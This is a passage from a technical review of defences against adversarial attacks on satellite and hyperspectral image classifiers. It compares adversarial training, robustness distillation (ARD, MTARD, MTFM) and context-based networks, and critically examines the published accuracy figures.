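Pretraining helps most when the overhead-image dataset is small. On EuroSAT, which is fairly large, it may matter little for clean accuracy. *Balanced Multi-Task Attention for Satellite Image Classification* (2025) reports 97.23% for a network trained from random weights, 1.34 percentage points below a pretrained ResNet-50. Standard pretraining also teaches the network features that an attacker can reverse, which adversarial training then has to correct.

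An alternative is to include attacks in pretraining. *Self-supervised Contrastive Learning for Improving the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* does this without labels. The method makes two versions of each image, one randomly altered and one attacked, and trains the network to represent them in nearly the same way. Developers can therefore use unlabelled satellite images.

### The first demonstration and RSAT

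Xu, Du and Zhang were the first to demonstrate adversarial training for overhead scene classification, in *Assessing the Threat of Adversarial Examples on Deep Neural Networks* (2021). In their review of the field, Xu and colleagues report that the training made the networks much more resistant, but that the evaluation used only FGSM. It therefore did not establish how much of the protection would survive a many-step attack.

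Later work calls the method remote sensing adversarial training, or RSAT. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training under Hyperspectral Image*, describe its two parts. The developer first trains the network on clean images alone, so that it learns the classes before any attack begins. Adversarial training then starts from those weights, using the sum of two ordinary classification losses:

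$$L_{\text{RSAT}} = L(\theta, x', y) + L(\theta, x, y)$$

Here $x'$ is the attacked copy of $x$. The joint loss is exactly twice the equal mix of clean and attacked losses above, so the same weights minimise both. RSAT is therefore close to Goodfellow and colleagues' original method, with a period of clean training first. The joint loss compares each output with the true label, so it only indirectly encourages the network to give both copies the same label, whereas TRADES compares the two outputs with each other.

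Pretraining on clean images plausibly helps, because a network learns little from adversarial examples before it can distinguish the classes. But pretraining can also leave the network overconfident in fragile features. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues give this as the reason RSAT withstood strong attacks less well than plain adversarial training on hyperspectral images.

In a later variant of adversarial training, Cheng and colleagues (2021) trained a second network to generate the attacks, so that the classifier would see a wider range of them. For object detectors, Chan-Hon-Tong, Lenczner and Plyer (2021), in *Demotivate adversarial defense in remote sensing*, used a lighter method that adds a penalty to the loss instead of retraining on attacked images. FGSM lowered their undefended detectors' scores by up to 30%. The penalty recovered about 5% and did not change performance on clean images.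 Extra training images improved clean performance but gave no protection against FGSM. More data alone therefore cannot replace a defence, though it can reduce the accuracy lost to adversarial training.

### GARD's overhead tests

Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD) was a programme of DARPA, the US defence research agency. According to DOT&E, the Pentagon's office for operational testing, evaluations of AI robustness often relied on simple measures with little relevance to security. GARD's researchers instead defined scenarios that specify the system, the attacker and the limits on the attack. DARPA (2021) made the resulting tools, including Armory, public.

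The RESISC45 scenario assumes a classifier that labels images in real time while an operator watches passively or not at all. To imitate a physical attack, the scenario has the attacker prepare one "universal" change in advance and apply it to every image. GARD tests both an untargeted perturbation, which may alter the whole image but must not be obvious at a quick glance, and a targeted patch, which may cover up to 25% of the image.

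That limit allows large patches. A quarter of a 256 × 256 tile is a square 128 pixels a side. At RESISC45's range of resolutions, this square would be between 26 metres and 3.8 kilometres wide on the ground, so someone could realistically lay out a patch that size only for the sharpest images.

The standard DenseNet-121 had 93% clean accuracy, 6% under the perturbation and 23% under the patch. Armory's baseline defence is JPEG compression, which discards fine detail from the image before classification. This lowered clean accuracy by one point and raised accuracy under the perturbation to 40%, but accuracy under the patch fell to 21%. A large patch is a coarse pattern, so compression does not remove it.

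The 40% figure probably overstates the real protection. Armory's grey-box test used changes designed against the undefended network, whereas an adaptive attacker would include the compression in the attack. These figures are only baselines for GARD's research teams to improve on, and none comes from adversarial training.

Compression did no better in Armory's other satellite tests. So2Sat combines radar and optical images for classifying types of urban and natural area. A patch covering 5% of either the radar or the optical data reduced accuracy to zero, with or without compression. Compression also lowered clean accuracy from 58.3% to 55.6%. On xView, an object-detection dataset, compression reduced the clean score (mean average precision, from 0 to 1) from 0.284 to 0.232. Under an attack with 50-pixel patches, the scores were 0.142 without compression and 0.139 with it. That test used only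 100 images.

### Braun and colleagues' percentages

Braun, Reisman and colleagues (2022), in *Achieving Adversarial Robustness in Deep Learning-Based Overhead Imaging*, compared three ways to protect systems that help military and intelligence analysts find and classify targets. The first checks the output against other information about activity at the site, the second analyses the network's internal representations, and the third uses biologically inspired techniques to prevent attacks from succeeding. The researchers found the third most effective, with improvements of up to 34.6% over ordinary augmentation (random changes to the training images) and up to 80.4% over a model without any such defence.

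The abstract doesn't specify whether these percentages are percentage points or relative gains. If ordinary augmentation gave 50% accuracy under attack, a gain of 34.6 percentage points would raise it to 84.6%, but a relative gain of 34.6% would raise it to only 67.3%. If the 80.4% is also in points, the unprotected model labelled at most 19.6% of attacked images correctly, which is plausible under a white-box attack. "Up to" means that each number is the best of several results, and the two may come from different tests.

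The abstract doesn't report clean accuracy either, so the study is evidence that changes to training can help on overhead targets, but it can't show whether they avoid the usual loss of accuracy.

### EuroSAT and AID under many-step attacks

Tasneem and Islam (2024), in *Improve Adversarial Robustness of AI Models in Remote Sensing*, report the most complete set of clean and robust accuracies. They trained on 70% of each dataset and tested on the other 30%, and reduced the AID images to 200 × 200 pixels. Training ran for 100 epochs on clean images and copies altered by a ten-step PGD attack.

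Adversarial training lowered clean accuracy from 88% to 80.5% on EuroSAT and from 71.5% to 61% on AID. These costs of 7.5 and 10.5 points are well beyond sampling error, since the test sets had about 8,100 and 3,000 images. The benefit depended heavily on the budget:

| Dataset | Budget (levels) | Relative fall in attack success | Break-even share of attacked images |
|---|---|---|---|
| EuroSAT | 2 | 77% | 11% |
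| EuroSAT | 4 | 38% | 20% |
| EuroSAT | 10 | 2% | 83% |
| AID | 2 | 44% | 30% |
| AID | 4 | 15% | 53% |
| AID | 10 | 3% | 85% |

The last column is the share of images attackers would have to alter for the hardened and standard models to make the same number of errors overall. Below that share, the hardened model makes more. The share is the loss in clean accuracy divided by the sum of that loss and the gain in robust accuracy. For EuroSAT at 4 levels, it is 7.5/(7.5 + 30.5), or about 20%. The calculation treats all errors as equally serious, which will often be wrong for a user worried about attacks on particular sites.

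Adversarial training lowered clean accuracy more on AID than on EuroSAT and gave less protection against attack. AID has about 230 training images per class, compared with about 1,900 for EuroSAT, which fits the view that a shortage of data causes much of the accuracy loss. AID images also contain about ten times as many pixel values for the attacker to change.

The network's small size is a serious limitation. It has three main convolutional layers and about 167,000 weights, compared with about 25 million in a ResNet-50. Its 88% accuracy on EuroSAT is nine points below the 97.23% that a better network reached from random weights, and Mądry and colleagues found that resisting attacks takes more capacity than labelling clean images. A larger network might keep more accuracy on both clean and attacked images, so these results show a trade-off for a small model and are weaker evidence of the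 best accuracy achievable on these datasets.

Tasneem and Islam also tried to improve the balance between clean and robust accuracy with augmentation. SaliencyMix pastes the most informative part of one training image into another and mixes their labels in proportion. It raised the standard model's clean accuracy on EuroSAT from 88% to 91%, but lowered the adversarially trained model's from 80.5% to 76%. Robust accuracy at 4 levels rose from 30.5% to 35%. Rotations, flips and similar changes had much the same effect. Augmentation therefore doubled the gap in clean accuracy between the two models, from 7.5 to 15 points. The pattern suggests that this was mostly because the small network could not fit harder images and resist attacks at the same time.

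They combined SaliencyMix with training that penalises changes in the network's explanation map, a heat map of the image regions that support each label. An attack that changes the label often changes this map as well, so keeping the map stable should make the label harder to change. One version, Int-Adv, also trains on attacked images. Another, Int2, penalises the change in the map caused by an attack on the label, but does not train directly on attacked images. These are the EuroSAT results at 4 levels:

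| Training, with SaliencyMix | Clean | PGD | BIM | FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 76% | 35% | 34.5% | 43.1% |
| Int-Adv | 53% | 41.2% | 41.2% | 43.1% |
| Int2 | 80% | 42.2% | 25.6% | 34.5% |

Int2 looks best under PGD, and Tasneem and Islam conclude that explanation-based training with SaliencyMix offers the best balance. But BIM, the basic iterative method, is nearly the same attack as PGD without the random start, so the two should give similar results, as they do for the other two models. For Int2, BIM lowered accuracy by 17 points more than PGD did, and even the one-step FGSM did more damage than PGD. A one-step attack outperforming an iterative one is the first sign of gradient masking on Athalye and colleagues' list, although a mistake in the PGD test or the table could also explain the result. Int2's robust accuracy is at most 25.6%, which is lower than that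 of plain adversarial training. Int-Adv's robustness is more credible, but the method lowers clean accuracy by 38 points.

An FGSM-only test, like the one for RSAT, can overstate a model's robustness. In the first row, accuracy was 43.1% under FGSM but 35% under PGD. That network had trained against PGD, and the gap could be much wider for one trained only against FGSM.

### The published results together

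A dash marks a missing figure. Arrows run from the standard model to the defended one, and all accuracies are percentages.

| Year | Dataset | Model and defence | Attack and budget | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | — | RSAT | FGSM, — | — | — |
| 2020 | RESISC45 | DenseNet-121, JPEG compression | Universal perturbation, not obvious at a glance | 93 → 92 | 6 → 40 |
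| 2020 | RESISC45 | DenseNet-121, JPEG compression | Universal patch, up to 25% of image | 93 → 92 | 23 → 21 |
| 2021 | So2Sat | Radar and optical network, JPEG compression | Patch, 5–15% of image | 58.3 → 55.6 | 0 → 0 |
| 2022 | Overhead targets | Biologically inspired techniques | — | — | — |
| 2024 | EuroSAT | Small network, adversarial training | PGD, 2 levels | 88 → 80.5 | 3 → 62.5 |
| 2024 | EuroSAT | Small network, adversarial training | PGD, 4 levels | 88 → 80.5 | 0 → 30.5 |
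| 2024 | EuroSAT | Small network, adversarial training | PGD, 10 levels | 88 → 80.5 | 0 → 1.5 |
| 2024 | EuroSAT | Small network, adversarial training, SaliencyMix | PGD, 4 levels | 91 → 76 | 0.05 → 35 |
| 2024 | EuroSAT | Small network, Int-Adv, SaliencyMix | PGD, 4 levels | 91 → 53 | 0.05 → 41.2 |
| 2024 | EuroSAT | Small network, Int2, SaliencyMix | BIM, 4 levels | 91 → 80 | 0.02 → 25.6 |
| 2024 | AID | Small network, adversarial training | PGD, 2 levels | 71.5 → 61 | 3.8 → 28.4 |
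| 2024 | AID | Small network, adversarial training | PGD, 4 levels | 71.5 → 61 | 0.7 → 9.9 |
| 2024 | AID | Small network, adversarial training | PGD, 10 levels | 71.5 → 61 | 0 → 1.9 |

The RESISC45 and EuroSAT rows do not compare compression and adversarial training on equal terms. A universal perturbation has to work on every image, which makes it weaker than a PGD attack computed separately for each one. The compression results also come from an attack that did not account for the defence.

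### Work from 2025 and 2026, and foundation models

Recent papers add more about how hardened models fail than about how much accuracy they lose. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues examined which classes adversarially trained networks confuse. On EuroSAT and SAT-4, another set of optical satellite images, the errors were spread fairly evenly across classes. This is reassuring, because an overall accuracy loss of a few points could otherwise hide very poor accuracy on one important class.

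*ARMOR* (2026) addresses the shortage of data in aerial object detection. It masks the background and pastes random patches onto the objects, instead of computing an attack for every batch. The method uses the existing bounding boxes, so it needs no extra labels. The paper reports that this reduces robust overfitting and protects well, including against attackers who knew about the defence. Clarysse and colleagues had found that training on masked images can reduce robustness when data is scarce, so what the patches hide probably matters.

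Foundation models are large networks that developers pretrain on broad collections of images and then adapt to many tasks. Hardening one could give many overhead-image classifiers better starting weights. The need is also greater, because an attacker who downloads a public foundation model already has most of the weights of any classifier built on it.

Research on the robustness of remote sensing foundation models is at an early stage. *REOBench* (2025) was, by its own account, the first study of it, as earlier work had covered only networks built for one task. *RemoteShield* (2026) aims to make models that take both images and text robust to realistic disturbances in either input, rather than to an attacker who searches for the worst case. *GeoThreat* (2026) presents targeted attacks that transfer between large vision-language models for satellite images. The defences it reviews include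 adversarial training assisted by image reconstruction, but that method is for scene classifiers.

No one seems to have published clean and robust accuracies for an adversarially trained foundation model on any of the common overhead datasets, or for any adversarially trained model on Functional Map of the World. Huang and Hu still list robust scene classification as an open challenge. A useful first experiment would be to adapt one foundation model to RESISC45 twice, with standard and adversarial training, and attack both versions with AutoAttack over a range of perturbation budgets. This would separate the accuracy lost to adversarial training from the accuracy lost to using a small network, which is not possible with the EuroSAT and AID results.

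## Copying robustness from a trained teacher model

Training a large network adversarially takes much more computing than standard training. In *MTFM*, Rogannagari and Islam (2025) took 242 seconds per epoch to train a ResNet-152 on PatternNet with standard training and 2,600 seconds with adversarial training. A developer with classifiers for several sensors and regions would have to repeat the adversarial training for each one. Instead, the developer can harden one large network, the teacher, and pass its robustness to other networks, the students.

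Vaishnavi, Eykholt and Rahmati (2022) argue in *Transferring Adversarial Robustness Through Robust Representation Matching* that developers retrain their models often and expect few attacks. Developers therefore need a defence that takes little compute to repeat and leaves clean accuracy almost unchanged. Copying robustness from a teacher could also help when the target dataset is too small for adversarial training to work well, or when the final classifier must run on a small device.

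### Fine-tuning a hardened network

The simplest way to reuse a hardened network is to replace its last layer with one for the new classes and continue training. *Adversarially robust transfer learning* (Shafahi, Saadatpanah and colleagues, 2019) found that robustness depends mainly on the earlier layers, which turn an image into a list of numbers called features. Retraining only the last layers on clean images preserved robust accuracy, but it dropped suddenly when more layers were retrained.

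Freezing the earlier layers protects robustness but makes it harder for the network to fit the new classes. Shafahi and colleagues therefore let every layer train, but added a penalty, with weight $\lambda$, for moving an image's features away from those of the original robust network. These are their results for a network moved from CIFAR-100 to CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8 levels:

| Penalty weight $\lambda$ | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
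|---|---|---|
| 0.0000001 | 89.07% | 0.61% |
| 0.001 | 86.15% | 4.70% |
| 0.0025 | 81.90% | 15.42% |
| 0.005 | 79.35% | 17.61% |
| Earlier layers frozen | 72.05% | 17.70% |

A weight of 0.005 kept the robustness of the frozen network and raised clean accuracy by 7 points. But adversarially training the same type of network directly on CIFAR-10 gave 87.25% clean accuracy and 45.84% accuracy under attack, so copying was a poor substitute when images were plentiful. With very few images per class, Shafahi and colleagues found that transfer from a robust ImageNet network beat direct adversarial training on both measures.

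Rogannagari and Islam tried similar options on overhead images. They took a robust ResNet-50 from PatternNet, with an added self-attention layer that relates distant parts of the image, and fine-tuned it on AID. The patch covers 64 × 64 pixels of a 224 × 224 image:

| Layers retrained | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under patch |
|---|---|---|
| All | 89.73% | 50.65% |
| All but the first 25 | 89.30% | 61.60% |
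| Last layer only | 77.90% | 64.30% |

Freezing the first 25 layers kept most of the robustness at almost no cost in clean accuracy, which makes it a sensible first choice.

A developer can also adversarially attack the training images during fine-tuning. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) compares 1,440 such training runs on six datasets and finds that retraining the whole network works best overall. Robust starting weights were clearly best when computing power was limited, but with more of it, ordinary pretraining on large labelled datasets gave the best average results across clean images, three attack norms and common image degradation. *Initialization Matters for Adversarial Transfer Learning* (2023), however, concludes that robust pretraining is necessary. The findings may differ partly because the first study used a wider range of tests.

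Robust starting weights don't necessarily reduce clean accuracy on the new task. *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (2020) reports that robust weights matched or beat standard weights on 12 image classification tasks after full fine-tuning.

### Distillation from one teacher

Fine-tuning keeps the teacher's architecture. Distillation trains a different network, often a smaller one, to imitate the teacher's output:

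$$\min_\theta \; \alpha t^2\, \text{KL}\big(S^t(x), T^t(x)\big) + (1-\alpha)\, L\big(S(x), y\big)$$

$S$ and $T$ are the outputs of the student and teacher, and $\alpha$ is the weight on imitating the teacher rather than matching the true label. The temperature $t$ divides the class scores before the softmax function. Scores of 10, 7 and 4 give probabilities of 0.95, 0.05 and 0.002 at a temperature of 1, but 0.37, 0.33 and 0.30 at 30. The higher temperature gives the student a clearer signal of which wrong classes the teacher scores highly.

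Goldblum, Fowl and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Distillation*, distilled a robust ResNet-18 into MobileNetV2, a network designed for mobile devices, using only clean CIFAR-10 images. The teacher had 44.46% robust accuracy and the student 38.21%. Putting 5% of the training loss's weight on the true labels raised the student's clean accuracy from 76.86% to 91.58% but reduced its robust accuracy to 9.65%.

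Vaishnavi and colleagues later showed that the robustness from this method can be largely illusory. A student trained at a temperature of 30 learns very large scores, which mask its gradient at the usual temperature of 1. They repeated the experiment with a ResNet-50 student and set the temperature to 30 during the attack, which restores the gradient without changing any predicted label. Robust accuracy fell to 2.83% with a ResNet-18 teacher and 20.89% with a simpler VGG11 teacher.

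Goldblum and colleagues' main method, adversarially robust distillation (ARD), holds up better. It attacks each training image and teaches the student to match the teacher's output for the clean version. A MobileNetV2 trained this way had 79.47% clean and 50.22% robust accuracy, compared with 80.50% and 46.90% after ordinary adversarial training. *Mitigating Accuracy-Robustness Trade-off via Balanced Multi-Teacher Adversarial Distillation* (Zhao, Wang and Wei, 2023) reports 48.20% accuracy under AutoAttack for a ResNet-18 trained with ARD, against 43.49% with adversarial training. AutoAttack's score-ratio loss is unaffected by large scores, so the gain is probably real. However, ARD took 41 hours, as long as adversarial training, while distillation on clean images took five.

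Vaishnavi and colleagues' own method trains the student without attacks. The student sees only clean images and learns to match the teacher's features instead of its outputs. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-50 student reached 80.32% clean and 48.67% robust accuracy in 32 minutes, not counting the teacher's training. Standard adversarial training took 30 hours and reached 85.50% and 48.38%. The test was a white-box attack that could change pixel values by up to 8 levels, so copied features can provide real robustness, though clean accuracy here was about 5 points lower than with standard adversarial training.

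The student became less robust unless the weight on the true labels stayed below about 0.01. Students much simpler than their teacher also learned poorly. With a ResNet-50 teacher and an $\ell_2$ budget of 1, a ResNet-18 student had 40.56% robust accuracy, but a VGG11 student had only 23.74%.

### A clean teacher and a robust teacher

A robust teacher usually has mediocre accuracy on clean images, and its student inherits that along with the robustness. Multi-Teacher Adversarial Robustness Distillation (MTARD) adds a second teacher trained only on clean images. The student imitates the clean teacher on clean images and the robust teacher on attacked ones.

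The teachers pull the student in different directions, and the one with more confident outputs tends to dominate. Zhao and colleagues' improved version, B-MTARD, adjusts each teacher's temperature until both are about equally confident on average. It also raises the weight of whichever teacher's loss has fallen less since training began. These are their results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, AutoAttack |
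|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.57% | 0.00% |
| Adversarial | 84.20% | 43.49% |
| RSLAD (one robust teacher) | 83.99% | 50.98% |
| MTARD | 87.36% | 46.18% |
| B-MTARD | 88.20% | 47.44% |

The second teacher in B-MTARD raises clean accuracy by about 4 points over RSLAD but lowers robust accuracy by about 3.5 points. *Distilling Adversarial Robustness Using Heterogeneous Teachers* (2024) likewise describes MTARD as high in clean accuracy but seldom the most robust. *Improving Adversarial Robustness Through Adaptive Learning-Driven Multi-Teacher Knowledge Distillation* (Ullah, Zaidi and Munir, 2025) uses several adversarially trained teachers instead of pairing a clean teacher with a robust one, and *MMT-ARD* (2025) extends that pairing to models that process both images and text.

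### Multi-Teacher Feature Matching

MTARD compares class probabilities, so the teachers and student need the same list of classes. This rules out pairing a PatternNet teacher with a UC Merced student, because PatternNet has 38 classes and UC Merced has 21. Rogannagari and Islam's Multi-Teacher Feature Matching (MTFM) compares features instead, so a teacher trained on one overhead dataset can be used to train a student on another.

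The developer first trains two teachers on the source dataset, one on clean images and one with PGD attacks. The student then trains on the target dataset. For each image, the developer compares the student's features with those of both teachers. A ResNet-152 produces 2,048 features and a ResNet-18 only 512, so a small extra network called a projection head converts each set into 512 numbers in a shared space. The loss for each teacher is one minus the cosine similarity:

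$$L_{\text{feat}} = 1 - \frac{s \cdot u}{\|s\|\,\|u\|}$$

Here $s$ and $u$ are the projected features of the student and the teacher. In a two-feature example with $s = (3, 4)$ and $u = (4, 3)$, the cosine is 24/25, so the loss is 0.04. Doubling $s$ to $(6, 8)$ gives the same loss, because the loss depends only on the directions of $s$ and $u$.

The total loss combines three terms:

$$L = 0.2\,L_{\text{CE}} + \lambda_{\text{nat}} L_{\text{nat}} + \lambda_{\text{adv}} L_{\text{adv}}, \qquad \lambda_{\text{nat}} = \frac{L_{\text{nat}}}{L_{\text{nat}}+L_{\text{adv}}}, \quad \lambda_{\text{adv}} = \frac{L_{\text{adv}}}{L_{\text{nat}}+L_{\text{adv}}}$$

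$L_{\text{CE}}$ is the ordinary classification loss, and the other two are the feature losses for the clean and robust teachers. Both teachers' weights start at 0.4 and then change with the losses. For example, if the clean teacher's loss is 0.20 and the robust teacher's is 0.60, the weights become 0.25 and 0.75. The terms then contribute 0.05 and 0.45, so a loss three times as large contributes nine times as much. If the robust teacher's loss later falls to 0.30, the weights change to 0.40 and 0.60.

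Rogannagari and Islam divided each dataset into 70% for training, 20% for validation and 10% for testing. All networks started from ImageNet weights and trained for ten epochs, and the accuracies are averages of three runs. These are the results for ResNet-50 classifiers, with ResNet-152 teachers for MTARD and MTFM. "Plain transfer" is a robust ResNet-50 fine-tuned from the source dataset, and "patch" is accuracy under the 64-pixel patch:

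| Model | AID: clean | AID: patch | UC Merced: clean | UC Merced: patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 91.73% | 3.97% | 88.09% | 15.83% |
| PGD-trained | 84.87% | 45.93% | 85.56% | 70.00% |
| MTARD | 76.43% | 67.45% | 86.82% | 77.17% |
| Plain transfer, PatternNet | 78.07% | 69.33% | 92.85% | 82.83% |
| MTFM, PatternNet | 88.23% | 76.97% | 90.95% | 81.83% |
| Plain transfer, EuroSAT | 88.00% | 81.52% | 82.70% | 77.00% |
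| MTFM, EuroSAT | 90.01% | 76.66% | 90.95% | 79.00% |

On AID, the patch made the standard model predict the attacker's chosen label for 96.03% of images. MTFM reduced that to 9.68% with PatternNet teachers and 2.14% with EuroSAT teachers.

### Does MTFM keep clean accuracy?

Rogannagari and Islam's AID results contradict their statement that robustness can transfer without reducing clean accuracy. With PatternNet teachers, the ResNet-50 lost 3.5 points of clean accuracy. That is about 35 more errors in a test set of 1,000 images, which is more than sampling error would explain. It lost 1.7 points with EuroSAT teachers, which could be chance. All four ResNet-18 students on AID also had lower clean accuracy than the standard model, by 0.6 to 4.2 points.

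On UC Merced, every MTFM student beat the standard model. But the ResNet-50's gain, from 88.09% to 90.95%, is only about six of the 210 test images. The baseline is also weak, since Helber and colleagues' ResNet-50 reached 96.42% on the same dataset, though with slightly more training data. A better-trained standard model might have beaten MTFM.

The amount of training data may explain the difference between the datasets. UC Merced has about 70 training images per class in this split, so features from a larger overhead dataset can make up for missing data. AID has over three times as many per class, so the standard model needs those features less.

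### Where plain transfer did better

With PatternNet as the source, plain transfer beat MTFM on UC Merced both on clean images and under the patch. With EuroSAT as the source and AID as the target, plain transfer was almost 5 points more accurate than MTFM under the patch and only 2 points less accurate on clean images. Across the eight combinations of source, target and student network, MTFM had higher clean accuracy in six, and plain transfer had higher accuracy under the largest patch in five. These counts use the better MTFM student where there were two. As in MTARD, the second teacher seems to favour clean accuracy over robustness.

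MTFM's largest gain over plain transfer, 10 points of clean accuracy on AID with PatternNet, may partly reflect which transferred model it was compared with. That model's clean accuracy and training time closely match those of the self-attention network with only its last layer retrained. The same network had over 89% clean accuracy when more layers were retrained, so a different version of plain transfer might have closed the gap.

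Results for ResNet-18 students were less consistent. On UC Merced, a student of ResNet-152 teachers trained on PatternNet had 61.33% accuracy under the largest patch, below the PGD-trained model's 63.66%. With ResNet-50 teachers, accuracy rose to 71.83%, as Vaishnavi and colleagues' results on simple students would suggest. But on AID, accuracy was higher with ResNet-152 teachers (69.90%) than with ResNet-50 teachers (64.50%).

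### How strong was the attack?

Rogannagari and Islam designed each patch against a standard model trained on the target dataset. This grey-box test doesn't show whether the MTFM student would resist an adaptive attack designed against it. Some of the student's apparent robustness may come from the patches transferring poorly from one network to another.

The results suggest that the patch attack was weak. An attacker who optimised a patch against these models should do at least as well with a larger one, but accuracy sometimes rose with patch size. With PatternNet teachers, the ResNet-50 student on UC Merced had 81.16% accuracy under a 48-pixel patch and 81.83% under a 64-pixel patch. For the PGD-trained ResNet-18 on AID, accuracy rose from 50.41% to 61.34% as the patch grew.

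There is also reason to doubt that MTFM would withstand a white-box attack. Vaishnavi and colleagues' students began to lose robustness when the weight on the true labels rose above 0.01, whereas MTFM uses 0.2, and its second teacher is not robust. The two methods use different losses, so the same threshold may not apply. Besides a white-box test, it would be useful to train a control student with two standard teachers, to show how much of the protection comes from the robust teacher.

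The comparison with PGD training is not quite fair either. The PGD-trained models learned to resist changes across the whole image, with a perturbation limit of 0.2, but were tested on patches. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that limit is 51 levels out of 255, more than six times the usual 8. Such training can lower clean accuracy without preparing the network for a patch. A model trained on patch attacks would be a better baseline, and MTFM's 31-point lead over PGD training on AID is little guide to how it would compare with one.

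A patch's size on the ground also matters because an attacker would have to lay it out. If the network receives the whole tile, a 64-pixel patch would be about 22 metres wide in UC Merced, which is feasible, and between about 86 metres and 1.4 kilometres wide in AID.

### Training time, with the teachers included

Training a ResNet-50 student on AID took 81 seconds per epoch with MTFM and PatternNet teachers, compared with 314 for PGD training and 369 for MTARD. On UC Merced, the times were 38, 93 and 110 seconds, respectively. Plain transfer was faster, at 39 seconds on AID and 33 on UC Merced.

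These times exclude training the teachers. The two PatternNet teachers together took 2,842 seconds per epoch, while each AID student saved 233 seconds per epoch compared with PGD training. If all models trained for the same number of epochs, a developer would need to train 13 AID students before MTFM saved any time overall, or 53 students on UC Merced, where each saves 55 seconds per epoch. Plain transfer needs only one robust ResNet-50, which took 907 seconds per epoch on PatternNet, and four AID students would save enough time to make up for training it. MTFM therefore saves computing time mainly for developers who already have suitable teachers or maintain many classifiers.

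## Defences that use spatial context, spectral bands and extra sensors

Adversarial training and distillation change how a network learns. A developer can also change the information a classifier uses to assign each label, by including the surrounding scene, many spectral bands or a second sensor. An attacker who controls only part of that information should then do less damage.

Researchers have tested this idea mostly on hyperspectral images, which can record hundreds of narrow bands for each pixel. The task is usually to label every pixel of one large scene, rather than give a whole tile one label. *Masked Spatial-Spectral Autoencoders Are Excellent Hyperspectral Defenders* (Qi, Gong and colleagues, 2022) uses two standard scenes. The Pavia University scene, from Italy, has 610 × 340 pixels and 103 bands, with 42,776 pixels labelled as one of nine classes such as asphalt, meadows or bare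 soil. The Salinas scene, from California, has 54,129 labelled pixels in 16 classes, mostly crops.

### Using the rest of the scene

A pixel's spectrum often identifies its material, so a network can label the pixel with little help from its surroundings. To fool such a network, an attacker needs to change only that pixel or its close neighbours. Xu, Du and Zhang (2021), in *Self-Attention Context Network*, designed SACNet to use the whole scene. Its main component is self-attention, which Rogannagari and Islam also added to their ResNet-50. In its basic form, self-attention replaces each pixel's features with a weighted average over all pixels:

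$$z_i = \sum_j w_{ij}\, v_j, \qquad w_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j)}{\sum_m \exp(q_i \cdot k_m)}$$

Here $v_j$ holds the features of pixel $j$. The network computes $q_i$ from the features of pixel $i$ and $k_j$ from those of pixel $j$, and the weight $w_{ij}$ is large when $q_i$ and $k_j$ match. Suppose a meadow pixel takes 10% of its average from itself and 90% from other meadow pixels. If the weights stay the same, shifting only that pixel's features by 10 units moves the average by 1 unit, while shifting every pixel's features by 10 units in the same direction moves it by 10. Context is therefore a better defence against a patch on the ground than against someone who can edit the whole image file. The tests below nevertheless use attacks on the whole scene.

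Tu, He and colleagues (2023), in *A New Context-Aware Framework for Defending Against Adversarial Attacks*, argue that context is unreliable if it mixes different classes. Their network, RCCA, is trained with an extra loss to recognise which pixels belong to the same class, so that it can treat context from the same class and from other classes differently. S3ANet, by Xu, Xu and colleagues (2024), adds attention between spectral bands and uses a pyramid of summaries at several scales for spatial context. The settings in its published code suggest grids of 1, 4, 9 and 36 regions, so the network would compare each pixel with 50 summaries instead of about 207,000 pixels.

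### How much context helps without adversarial training

Qi and colleagues compared SACNet with their own defence, MSSA, and with several ordinary classifiers. MSSA cuts each pixel's spectrum into short segments and randomly discards half of them, along with any changes the attacker made there. It can do this because neighbouring bands are largely redundant. Qi and colleagues show that land-cover types remain distinguishable even with 75% of the spectrum missing. MSSA also links similar regions of the scene, and it learns without labels by reconstructing the missing segments.

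These are overall accuracies on Pavia University. FGSM and BIM (a multi-step version of FGSM) had a budget of 16 levels, while DeepFool looks for the smallest change that causes a misclassification.

| Network | Clean | FGSM | BIM | DeepFool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four plain layers | 84.42% | 3.33% | 2.16% | 1.08% |
| HybridSN | 98.75% | 8.91% | 9.07% | 7.67% |
| WFCG (local context) | 99.63% | 39.04% | 20.77% | 9.95% |
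| SACNet | 96.17% | 57.56% | 57.44% | 56.89% |
| MSSA | 98.71% | 81.87% | 76.93% | 73.11% |

SACNet's 57% is less impressive given that meadows make up 45% of the test pixels. A classifier that always predicted "meadows" would score 45% under any attack. Averaged over the nine classes, SACNet's accuracy under FGSM was only 45.46%, compared with 79.04% for MSSA.

The attacks may also have been too weak. DeepFool had no stated perturbation budget, so it should eventually change nearly every label, yet it left more than half of SACNet's and MSSA's labels unchanged. Athalye and colleagues list this as a sign of gradient masking, although DeepFool may instead have needed more than its 40 steps. MSSA's random choice of bands makes its gradient vary from one run to the next. An adaptive attacker would average the gradient over many choices of bands, but none of these standard attacks does.

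### Adding adversarial training

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues applied plain adversarial training to six hyperspectral networks on four scenes. The budget was 8 levels, with five attack steps in training and 50 in the test. The table gives the results for the three context networks, with arrows from standard to adversarial training:

| Scene | Network | Clean accuracy (%) | Accuracy under 50-step PGD (%) |
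|---|---|---|---|
| Pavia University | SACNet | 96.01 → 97.14 | 65.01 → 71.48 |
| | RCCA | 96.87 → 95.21 | 67.32 → 73.98 |
| | S3ANet | 99.08 → 97.49 | 78.65 → 86.37 |
| Salinas | SACNet | 95.21 → 96.91 | 63.54 → 69.82 |
| | RCCA | 99.32 → 99.52 | 46.84 → 65.01 |
| | S3ANet | 99.94 → 99.92 | 76.31 → 89.16 |
| Houston | SACNet | 96.65 → 96.65 | 76.84 → 82.49 |
| | RCCA | 98.26 → 98.32 | 59.71 → 65.42 |
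| | S3ANet | 99.49 → 99.51 | 71.28 → 79.43 |
| Washington DC | SACNet | 97.55 → 98.15 | 85.11 → 87.10 |
| | RCCA | 96.08 → 95.39 | 26.30 → 41.31 |
| | S3ANet | 98.74 → 98.48 | 86.32 → 87.60 |

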